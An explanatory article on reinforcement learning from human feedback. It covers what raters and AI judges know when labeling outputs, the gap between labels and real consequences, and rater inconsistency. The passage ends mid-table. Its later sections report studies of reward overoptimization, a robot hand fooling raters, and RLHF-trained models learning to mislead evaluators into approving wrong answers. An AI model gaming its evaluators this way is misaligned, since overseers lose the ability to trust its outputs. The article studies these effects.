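# What human evaluators know when they judge AI outputs, and whether they ever see real outcomes

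## How ratings train a model, and four meanings of ground truth

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. In reinforcement learning generally, a system tries actions, receives a number for each, and shifts toward the actions that earn higher numbers. Traditionally, an engineer writes the rule that produces the number. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines RLHF as replacing that rule with human feedback, from which the system has to learn its objective.

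The method exists because for many tasks nobody can write a rule for what makes a good answer. No formula defines a helpful reply to a worried customer, for example, but a person can read two replies and pick the better one. A core intuition in Lambert's textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Researchers first applied the idea to simulated robots and Atari games, then to programs that summarize text, and later to chat assistants.

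An evaluator is anyone or anything whose judgment of an output is used in training, including raters, users and AI models. A rater is a person a company pays to judge outputs written for someone else. A user is the person who asked the question and may act on the answer. A label is one recorded judgment, such as "A is better than B" or a thumbs-up.

### From a label to a trained model

Recent surveys still cite *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) for the method's basic pipeline. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, started from GPT-3, a language model that could continue a text but often ignored instructions. They hired about 40 contractors, who supplied examples of good answers to some 13,000 prompts (the text that a person types in). The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The resulting model at least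 attempted what people asked of it.

Next, the model produced several outputs for the same prompt, and a rater ranked them. In the simplest case there are two outputs, and the label records which one the rater preferred. Ouyang and colleagues gathered rankings for about 33,000 prompts. They showed raters between four and nine outputs at a time because one ranking yields many pairs: six from four outputs and 36 from nine.

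From these labels they trained a reward model, which is a second model that predicts which outputs evaluators will prefer. It takes in a prompt and an output and returns one number, the score. To connect scores with labels, developers need an assumption about how a difference in score turns into a choice. The usual one, according to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is a ranking model that goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952. If the two outputs have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that the rater prefers A is

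$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1. Since $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, the function equals 1 divided by 1.37, or 0.73, so the reward model predicts that raters will choose A about 73 times in 100. A difference of zero gives 50 in 100, and a difference of 2 gives 88.

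Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible under the reward model. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 for a label favoring A and 1.31 for a label favoring B, so a run of labels for B would raise B's score and lower A's.

Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to both leaves the prediction unchanged. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that two reward functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same trained model if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. A high score therefore indicates only that raters would pick this output over the alternatives, which may have been poor. Lambert makes the same point about the labels,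 noting that the chosen answer is often incorrect and that sometimes every answer the rater sees is wrong.

A prediction of 73 in 100 is also only about what raters will choose, because the formula does not include whether A is true. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well their reward models predicted raters' choices by splitting the raters into groups. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters whose labels were in the training data and 69.6% of the choices of raters whose labels were not. The raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the reward model predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater's choice would have.

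In the last stage the reward model does the judging. The model in training, which researchers call the policy because they treat it as a rule for choosing outputs, receives a prompt and writes an output. The reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely in future. The aim of this stage is to maximize

$$\text{average of } r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

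where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output, $\pi$ the policy, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the copy, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only for outputs like the ones raters judged. A policy that wanders far from them can collect high scores that no rater would endorse.

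Rafailov and colleagues set out the exact solution to this problem. The best policy gives each output its old probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose two outputs start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, which corresponds to 73 raters in 100 preferring one of them. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the policy produces the preferred output 7.4 times as often as the other. With $\beta$ at 0.2, it does so 148 times as often. A fairly mild majority among raters can therefore lead the model to produce the preferred output almost every time, whether or not the majority was right.

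No person takes part in this stage. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on about 31,000 prompts without any human labels, and the reward model supplied every reward. In their set-up, the policy sees a customer's prompt, gives one response and receives its score, and then the episode ends. Nothing the customer later did with such an answer could affect the score.

Rafailov and colleagues propose direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO uses the exact solution in reverse, scoring each output by how much the policy has raised that output's probability above the frozen copy's, and puts this score into the Bradley–Terry formula. Training then adjusts the policy directly until its probabilities fit the labels.

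DPO changes how the model is trained but uses the same labels, so what evaluators know is the same under both methods.

### Human labels in 2026

Human raters are no longer the only source of reward. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model labels preferences in place of human raters. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) presents this as an answer to the difficulty of scaling human annotation. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two other sources, automatic checks and rubrics. Automatic checks are used mostly in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution. Rubrics break quality into written criteria that an AI judge scores one by one.

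Developers still use human labels alongside all of these, though outsiders cannot tell in what proportion. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) states that paid workers help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists user interactions with products such as ChatGPT, synthetic data, and material from vendors and experienced professionals, but does not show how much of this is preference labels. Lambert writes that the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. His chapter on synthetic data in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that AI-generated preferences perform about as well as human ones in academic work, yet the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive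 advantage.

Readers can't tell from the term "RLHF" alone who gave the labels, or when. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training, "RLHF" means training against a reward model that was already publicly available. The developers took the prompts from a well-known human preference dataset, but the reward model generated all the rewards, and the dataset's human labels were not used in this step.

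### Four meanings of ground truth

In machine learning, "ground truth" usually means the correct value against which a prediction is checked, but writers on RLHF use the phrase for different things. Rafailov and colleagues use it for the hidden reward function that they assume underlies raters' choices, so a reward model that predicts those choices perfectly has matched the ground truth in their sense. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrast a ground-truth rating of how desirable an output is with the human approval on which the reward model trains, and warn that a policy can exploit the gap between the two. A reward model that predicts raters perfectly could therefore still be seriously wrong about how desirable an output is.

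"Ground truth" can mean four different things when someone judges an AI output. Suppose a tenant with eight months left on her lease gives the lease to an AI assistant and asks whether she can leave early without losing her deposit. Clause 14 lets either side end the lease on 60 days' written notice, and requires the landlord to return the deposit, minus the cost of any damage, within 30 days of her departure. Suppose also that no local law overrides the clause. The assistant replies that she may leave if she gives 60 days' written notice, and that the landlord must then return the deposit.

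| Meaning | The question | What settles it for the tenant | When someone could first know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Is what the output says true? | The text of the lease | The day she asks |
| Specification | Does the output pass a stated check? | A checklist: cites the clause, gives the notice period, tells her to write | The day she asks |
| Consequence | What happened after someone acted on the output? | What the landlord does about the deposit | About three months later |
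| Interest | Was the person better off by her own considered standards? | Whether she is glad she left | Perhaps a year later |

In an easy case, all four meanings give the same result: the lease allows her to leave, the answer meets every criterion, the landlord pays, and she likes her new home. An evaluator who measured any one of these would, by luck, have measured the others too.

An answer can meet the specification without matching the facts if the checklist misses something. Suppose an amendment on the last page of the lease strikes out clause 14. An answer that quotes the clause, gives the notice period and tells her to write to the landlord would pass the whole checklist but be false. Conversely, "Yes, with 60 days' notice" is true under the original lease but fails the checklist because it omits the clause number. Lambert gives an example from instruction-following, a request for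 a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence starts with the letter g. A program can check the first letter of each sentence, but a dreadful poem can still pass.

In mathematics the two meanings nearly coincide, because the check compares an answer with a known solution, which is true unless the key contains an error. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* calls this kind of comparison "outcome verification", a common usage that is easy to misread. The "outcome" is a final answer that matched a key, not an observed result of someone acting on that answer.

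The outcome for the tenant doesn't always match whether the answer was true. Even if the assistant correctly tells her she may leave early, the landlord may keep the deposit in breach of clause 14, leaving her to decide whether the sum is worth a court case. If the lease instead allowed no early exit and the assistant wrongly told her she could leave, the landlord might still return the deposit because someone else was waiting to pay a higher rent. A developer who rewarded answers by whether the deposit came back would give the false answer full reward and the true one nothing.

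Interest is even further away, because a tenant who gets her deposit back on time may still spend the following winter on a long commute, wishing she had stayed. Or she may lose the deposit and think it a fair price for getting out of a damp apartment. A record of the bank transfer captures the consequence, but not whether she was glad or sorry. "Considered standards" refers to what she thinks once she knows how things went and has had time to reflect, not to her mood on moving day.

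There is some evidence that users' labels don't always match their interests in actual use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. The study also found users who sent messages the assistant had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

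Sharma and colleagues mostly measured potential, because a chat log seldom shows what a person went on to do, and they could see regret only when a user mentioned it in the conversation. They also do not show that the users who approved were the same users who later felt regret. They do not claim to know why approval was higher, and they allow that some people may have a settled wish to defer to an adviser. Still, a thumbs-up does not record how things turned out, and the study gives a reason to expect that in personal matters approval and outcomes will sometimes conflict.

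### An argument about labels and outcomes

With the four meanings apart, a worry about RLHF fits into three steps:

1. Whoever gives the label has not observed the consequence.
2. A model trained only on labels can learn about consequences only what the evaluators' beliefs carry.
3. So a method built on such labels does not train on outcomes.

"Outcomes" in the third step means consequences. Labels can still reflect facts. A rater who reads the lease carefully can label the assistant's answer according to what clause 14 says, and the model can learn from that label. The argument is about what the training signal contains, and it does not imply that the resulting model gives bad advice.

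The first step depends on when the evaluator judges and who the evaluator is. A rater judges the answer before the tenant has written to her landlord, and will never learn what happened. This judgment is foresight feedback, meaning that the evaluator gives it before knowing the consequences and so has to predict them. Ouyang and colleagues asked their raters to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted, and acknowledged that a rater who had only the prompt might infer wrongly.

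Early in the project, the researchers had raters mark whether an output was "potentially harmful", but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the output. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether an output contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected class, or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. Raters can answer most of these from the text alone. The researchers described these measures as proxies, meaning that they stand in for the thing one cares about. The project's main test of success was also a proxy, since it measured which outputs raters preferred on reading them. Raters preferred the outputs of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

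Other evaluators often know no more about the outcome than a rater does. An AI judge reads the same text as a rater would, at the same point in the process. A user who taps the thumbs-up at the end of a chat has usually not yet acted on the answer, although she may find out later how it turned out.

The second step relies on the fact that the reward model receives only a prompt and an output, neither of which shows whether the landlord pays. Casper and colleagues state more generally that if evaluators do not see all the information that matters, no function of what they were shown can express how desirable the output was. Under this condition, called partial observation, the evaluator sees only some of what determines how good an output or action was. A label can still contain the evaluator's guess about the missing part.

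An invented example shows how the raters' guess about the landlord affects their choices. The assistant offers the tenant two answers. Answer A tells her to give notice and move out. Answer B tells her to get the landlord's written agreement about the deposit first, which takes some time and loses her some goodwill. Suppose A is worth 10 points to her if the landlord returns the deposit and 0 if not, while B is worth 7 either way. The raters believe that landlords return deposits nine times in ten, so they value A at 9 on average. If their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with these values as scores, the gap of 2 means they choose A 88 times in 100.

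Suppose that landlords in her city actually pay six times in ten. A is then worth 6 on average, less than B, and raters who knew this would choose A only 27 times in 100. The raters who labeled the data didn't know it, so the reward model learns that A is better by 2 points, and the policy learns to recommend A. More labels from the same people would estimate the gap of 2 more precisely but would not correct the error, because the true rate of payment did not influence any of the labels.

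The second step is compatible with raters having accurate beliefs. A rater who has spent years advising tenants may know well how often landlords keep deposits, and her labels will carry some of that knowledge into the model. The word "only" in the premise also limits where it applies. Language models are trained on a vast amount of text before anyone rates them, including some by tenants describing what their landlords did. The premise is about what training on labels adds, and it applies most cleanly to the methods Kaufmann and colleagues cover in their survey, which is limited to those where human feedback is the only source of truth about the objective.

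A developer who wants to train on consequences has two options. One is to show evaluators the consequence before they judge, which makes the first premise false. For example, an evaluator would read the assistant's answer with a note that the tenant moved out in March and the landlord kept the deposit. Hindsight feedback is a judgment that an evaluator gives after seeing the consequences. The term also covers simulated consequences, such as a language model's account of what the landlord would probably do.

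The other way out is to take the reward from recorded events instead of an evaluator's opinion of the answer. The reward is 1 if the deposit came back within 30 days and 0 if it did not. The model no longer trains only on labels, so the second premise does not apply to it. A resolver, meaning the person, program or model that decides and records what the outcome was, still has to establish whether the deposit came back. In the tenant's case, the resolver could be a program that reads her bank statement, a housing court, the tenant herself filling in a form, or a language model that infers what happened from her later messages. They would not always record the same outcome. If the landlord returned half the deposit and claimed the rest for a stained carpet, the program would detect a payment, but the court might need a hearing to decide whether it was the right amount.

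## What paid raters are shown and what they can check

A rater who judges the assistant's answer to the tenant relies on what is on her screen, some written instructions, and what she already knows about leases. In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic both published pictures of their raters' screens and long passages of their instructions, so we know fairly exactly what those raters could check. Accounts of rating work in 2025 and 2026 come mainly from workers and reporters and are less complete.

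### What two laboratories asked of raters in 2022

Ouyang and colleagues showed OpenAI's raters a prompt beside one output at a time. Raters scored each output's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expressed a moral judgment, before ranking the outputs. The screen had a Skip button and a running clock but no search tool, though a rater could presumably open another browser tab.

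OpenAI wanted outputs to be helpful, truthful and harmless. One of its examples of an untruthful output was the claim that Hillary Clinton had served time in prison, an error that many raters could catch from memory. In the printed instructions, OpenAI does not ask raters to look anything up. Those instructions come from the project's final evaluations, in which raters put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness for most tasks. When raters labeled the data used to train the reward model, OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness to the user first, ahead of truthfulness.

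The researchers had dropped their question about "potentially harmful" outputs, but their list still included whether an output "gives harmful advice". To answer that question in the tenant's case, a rater has to guess what the landlord will do.

OpenAI chose its raters partly by testing whether they agreed with researchers about which texts were sensitive and which outputs were best. It also tested how well they answered delicate prompts, and asked which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. None of these tests covered knowledge of law, medicine or any other subject. Raters could skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues describe no similar rule for raters who understood the question but did not know the answer.

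For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic had raters hold the conversation themselves. A rater typed a request, saw two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued from there. She knew what she had meant by the question, which OpenAI's raters had to infer. But she may well have made the question up for the job, and a rater who made up a dispute with a landlord, for example, would have no deposit at stake. The researchers sent some raters a list of ideas, such as asking the model to rewrite a text in capital letters.

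Anthropic's detailed instructions asked raters to fact-check specific claims, to view any web link "with great suspicion" and never to reward the model for a falsehood. In one worked example, about introducing a new dog to a cat, a sample reply claimed that 70% of homes with several pets have trouble between the animals, and a note warned that the model had made the figure up. But elsewhere in the same paper, the researchers write that they did not expect raters to check facts to any significant extent. Raters often preferred replies containing links that did not work, which they could have discovered by clicking on them. A written instruction to check facts is therefore weak evidence that raters checked them.

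Pay may be part of the reason. A rater who earns a fixed sum per example makes less per hour by opening every link, and Casper and colleagues point out that this kind of pay gives raters a reason to cut corners. About 80% of Anthropic's data came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace that pays workers by the task. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage careful work on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour.

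### Time limits and unfamiliar subjects

Google's raters for Bard, its chatbot before Gemini, sometimes had as little as three minutes per answer, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which cites Bloomberg. In one task, workers received a question, the chatbot's response, and a few AI-generated sentences with their sources. Google warned in its training document that such answers often misrepresented the source or added things it did not contain. These raters had the sources they needed to check for such errors, but might not have had time to read long ones in three minutes.

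Until December 2024, people employed by the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic to evaluate Gemini's outputs were supposed to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, citing TechCrunch's reporting, describes new guidelines under which they could not skip such prompts. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note that the subject was outside their knowledge. One contractor replied that they had thought the point of skipping was to pass the task to someone better.

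Google answered that raters also judge style and format, which a person with no medical training can do for a medical answer. It added that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and help it measure how well its systems work. If so, at least some of these judgments were not used as training labels. Google did not say what happens to the raters' notes, and without them a reader can't tell from a score whether the rater understood the answer or only its layout.

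Outsiders do not know how many people do this work. The Nation (2025) reported that the number of Google's contractors is not public, and quoted one estimate of up to 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten firms.

### Credentialed experts and written criteria

By 2026, much of the money was going to people with professional qualifications. Mercor, a company that finds experts for AI developers, hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. A dermatologist could earn up to $250 an hour and a poet up to $150. A Swedish report, Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, gives Mercor's advertised range for lawyers as $60 to $150 an hour. Using figures that Mercor compiled from job sites, the same report puts average pay for AI trainers at $31 an hour and pay for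 simple tasks at $12 to $25.

These experts often write problems for a model instead of comparing two answers. Dagens PS describes clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make the model fail, after which the expert corrects its answer. Writing such problems is becoming difficult in some fields. The mathematician Bogdan Grechuk, who works for a competitor of Mercor, writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, and has seen the latest ChatGPT answer them in half an hour.

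Others write the rubrics that AI judges apply. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 Chinese feature from 凤凰网, follows a writer it calls Katya through two Mercor projects. In the first, several hundred people made up questions that a user might ask a chatbot, then wrote an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of what made an answer ideal. One task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the result. The feature attributes the demand for such lists to AI's success in programming, where a computer can test whether code runs. No comparable test exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy, so developers are paying professionals to write one.

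With a rubric, experts contribute their knowledge before seeing any output. A housing lawyer could write that a good answer to the tenant must cite the clause, mention the amendment, and recommend photographing the apartment before leaving. The lawyer presumably includes the photographs because she has seen them decide deposit disputes. Her experience then shapes thousands of later judgments, most of which she will never see. In the terms used earlier, the photograph criterion is a specification, and it rests on a forecast of what will help. If landlords in the tenant's city ignore photographs, answers will keep earning credit for recommending them until somebody revises the rubric.

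Katya's second project was closer to ordinary rating. She scored real conversations between a chatbot and its users, many of whom seemed to be practicing English in Malaysia and Vietnam. The criteria included how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. She could read the whole exchange, but she couldn't tell from a single conversation whether the user's English improved.

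Higher-paid raters may still be given too little time. A communications expert working for a leading AI laboratory through one of these brokers told Bianet's *Humans in the machine* that the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and that she received no pay for assignments that ran over. Experts may also submit a chatbot's judgment as their own. Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique the AI, and a company spokeswoman told Mint that some had been caught doing so.

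Katya's managers never told her whose model she was working on or what the project was for, and referred only to "the client". Reports like these therefore show what conditions exist in the trade, but readers can't use them to match a time limit or set of instructions to a particular released model.

### Why a rater may not know

Three things can keep a rater from knowing whether an answer is good, and each has a different remedy. Casper and colleagues list all three among the obstacles to good oversight.

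The first is that nobody showed her the information. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object by judging flat images of its movements. The images did not show depth, so the raters could not tell whether the hand had reached the object or was only in front of it. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object. A rater in the tenant's case would have the same problem if her screen showed the assistant's answer and clause 14, but not the amendment.

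A rater can also see all the relevant text and not understand it. The Gemini evaluators who received specialist prompts could read every word of an answer about a drug interaction, but a person without knowledge of pharmacology could not have told whether it was right. Similarly, a lease might make the tenant and her roommate "jointly and severally liable" for the rent. A rater who does not know that this lets the landlord demand the full amount from either of them will not catch an answer that gets it wrong, and the mistake could be expensive for the tenant.

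Lastly, she may have the document and the training but too little time to use them. If the lease runs to 40 pages and she has three minutes, she is unlikely to find the amendment. Casper and colleagues note that limits on time and attention can amount to partial observation even when a rater has all the information.

Tools and documents can supply missing information. In OpenAI's WebGPT project, raters compared answers that came with quotations from web pages, spending about ten minutes on each comparison. A search engine or a full copy of the lease would similarly help the tenant's rater, and a program that runs code lets a rater see what the code does instead of imagining it. Longer time limits and hourly pay reduce haste. Expertise helps with lack of understanding, but only within the limits of the expert's ability. Casper and colleagues class missing information and hurried mistakes as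 tractable, meaning that developers could address them while still using RLHF. They consider the difficulty of judging hard tasks fundamental, and cite a study in which raters with unlimited time still overlooked serious errors in summaries.

Their term "tractable" applies to information that already exists somewhere. Suppose the developer hires a housing lawyer for a whole afternoon and gives her the full lease and a legal database. She will find the amendment, and she should forecast the landlord's behavior better than a hurried generalist after looking up how local courts have ruled. But her label is still foresight feedback, because the landlord has not yet decided what to do. To learn what this landlord did, she would have to judge the answer three months later, when an untrained rater could also find out from the bank statement.

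### Whether the label reports a judgment the rater already held

Some researchers question whether a rater's label records an opinion at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a 1964 finding by the political scientist Philip Converse. When people answered the same political questions at different times, their earlier answers on several issues were poor predictors of their later ones. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues call such a response a non-attitude. They distinguish it from a constructed preference, which is a judgment formed on the spot from whatever stands out in the question. For example, patients' choices shift when a doctor describes a treatment's 10% mortality as 90% survival.

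The distinction matters for RLHF because developers use preferences mostly where they have no answer key. The lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, from the course on Lambert's textbook, gives as examples which poem is better and which tone is kinder. A rater is less likely to already have a settled view on such questions than on whether a date is correct.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in two existing datasets where the same person had scored similar items on a 100-point scale. People rated chatbot responses in PRISM and the harmfulness of requests in PluriHarms. The researchers used a program to find pairs of similar items and counted a pair as inconsistent if the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points. They found inconsistent scores in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

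The second figure covers seven pairs of PluriHarms requests, only three of which meant the same thing. In the other four, one request was worse, so a difference in scores could be correct. On the three equivalent pairs, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a request for much the same thing in more technical language.

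For PRISM, the researchers examined the 44 cases in which a person had scored the same response to the same prompt more than once and given inconsistent scores. They judged 25 of these to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers had already selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the 57% judged to be non-attitudes is not an estimate for all labels. The classification also depended partly on content. People have little reason to prefer one reply to a greeting over another, so an unstable score for such a reply counted as a non-attitude almost by definition.

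In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored requests 13 points higher for harm on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. If the inconsistency were random noise, it should have pushed the average about equally in both directions. Some of the gap may come from the scale, because a person who gives nearly everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The dataset has no independent measure of harm, so nobody knows which of the two verdicts was right.

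Ghafouri and colleagues concede that raters probably hold stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They propose that developers show raters a few items twice, vary the wording, and discard or give less weight to labels that fail these checks. They leave open whether this would improve a reward model. They also acknowledge that two raters could pass every such check and still understand "helpful" differently, if one consistently takes it to mean informative and the other comforting.

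*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly people hold a judgment they have just made. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from Anthropic's 2022 dataset. After four of the comparisons, the next page showed the response the participant had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to explain their choice. Participants did not object in 91% of these trials. One participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but when shown the rejected answer, which stated that Lucifer is a planet, praised it as "specific and accurate".

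The 91% is not a rate of false labels, because nobody switches a rater's choices in an ordinary project. Another reason for caution is that the participants saw only one response on the second page, and some of their explanations matched the answer they had originally chosen even though they reported nothing odd. Still, the experiment shows that people will give fluent reasons for a choice they did not make. A developer who asks raters to justify their labels therefore gets only weak evidence that each label reflects a considered judgment.

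Wu also measured how unreliable labels affect a reward model by reversing some of the labels in the Anthropic data. With 10% reversed, the smaller of two reward models became only 0.9 percentage points less accurate at predicting raters' choices, a drop that a developer could easily overlook. The average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected responses halved once about 16% of the labels were reversed, while for the larger model this took about 33%. The damage was far greater when Wu reversed the 30% of labels on which the two responses were closest, where a rater is most likely to be forming a preference on the spot.

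Other experiments changed raters' situation before they chose. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* reports a study in which people's beliefs about a system's capability significantly affected their preferences, and simple interventions could influence those beliefs. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested in three studies whether developers can steer people to express preferences that better fit the formula used in training. Wu cites their work as evidence that small changes in wording or display shift what raters choose.

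### What AI judges can see

An AI judge does not get tired, can read a 40-page lease in seconds, and may have learned more housing law than most raters. For many tasks, this partly makes up for raters' haste and lack of understanding, but the AI judge still has no access to a page that the developer left out of the prompt.

AI judges' answers also depend on how someone questions them. Wu gave fifteen language models the same kind of test as the human participants, calmly telling each one that it had chosen the response it had rejected. Nine of them corrected the mistake almost every time, usually with their earlier reasoning still in view. When Wu removed that reasoning, one model, DeepSeek-R1, accepted the false statement in 52% of trials, up from 1.5%. Open disagreement had a stronger effect. When Wu told the models that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider,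 the typical model gave in on 91% of trials. All fifteen models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may give in less often.

The prompts that developers write for AI judges show what information the judges have. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes several. One describes the judge as an expert rater of harmful responses, provides the conversation and the response, and requires a yes or no answer. Its criteria include whether the response gives "consequential advice without modesty or care". The judge can assess modesty from the text but has no information about what the advice led to.

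In another prompt from the same paper, the judge is given a Reddit question with two answers and has to predict which one readers are more likely to upvote. Readers had already voted, and other people could look up the totals, but the prompt leaves them out. Reddit readers usually vote without trying the advice, so even predicting every vote correctly would not show whether it had worked for the person who asked.

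## How often raters are right where an answer key exists

An ordinary preference dataset has no answer key, so nobody can count its wrong labels. To measure how often raters are right, researchers ask them to judge outputs already marked correct or incorrect, with the marks hidden, and then compare the judgments with the marks. The accuracy rate is the share of judgments that match. The false-approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as right. The false-approval rate matters more for training, because every false approval rewards a wrong answer.

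### What the hidden record can be

The answer key for a reading test is usually an answer that several careful people agreed on after reading the whole text. For a computer program, it is often a set of unit tests, each of which runs the program on one input and checks the result. A program that fails only on untested inputs therefore counts as correct. Some researchers plant an error in an output, so they know for certain about that error but not about any that were already there.

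All of these records concern facts or specifications. An answer key for the tenant's question could cover the amendment but not whether the landlord paid, so the accuracy rates below do not measure how well people predict consequences.

In some experiments a model replaces the raters as well. Human labels are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, took a reward model from Ouyang and colleagues' project, called it the "gold" model, and defined its scores as the ground truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels and then optimized outputs against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. In best-of-n sampling, where a model writes n outputs and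 the proxy picks one, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back where it started at twice that distance.

This shows how far a proxy can drift from the model that labeled its data. But the gold model had learned from raters. If raters tended to approve a certain kind of false answer, the gold model probably does too, and that answer would count as a success in the experiment. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, since their set-up does not capture the mismatch between labels and what people intend.

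Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) still use a gold model in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They had a reward model with 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 pairs of responses. They call this a real-world annotation set-up, though no person labeled any of the pairs. They found that the best achievable gain in gold score grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as long as the policy is allowed to move far enough from its starting point. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would therefore raise the gain by only about 41%. A developer can use this result to decide how many labels to buy, but not to estimate how many of them will be right.

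### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well real people judged a model's outputs before and after RLHF. The reading task used the QuALITY dataset. Each item had a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a question and, in this version, two possible answers. The model picked an answer and argued for it. The answer key was the choice of three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem from the APPS benchmark, and the program counted as correct if it passed all the unit tests, an average of 34.

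The evaluators were better qualified than many raters. For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers through Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and kept the 35 who did well enough in a training round. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20 students, who mostly studied computer science or electronic engineering and all had experience in Python. Readers had three minutes per item, with the passage on the screen, while programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgments. They rated their confidence that each output was correct from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

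The researchers trained three models. The first learned from a reward model that imitated people's judgments of arguments in the same reading task. The second learned from a general reward model built on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. The third wrote programs and was rewarded when its code passed the two simplest unit tests for each problem. The researchers used these tests to approximate human raters, who in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program.

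| Task and training reward | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 9.4 points |
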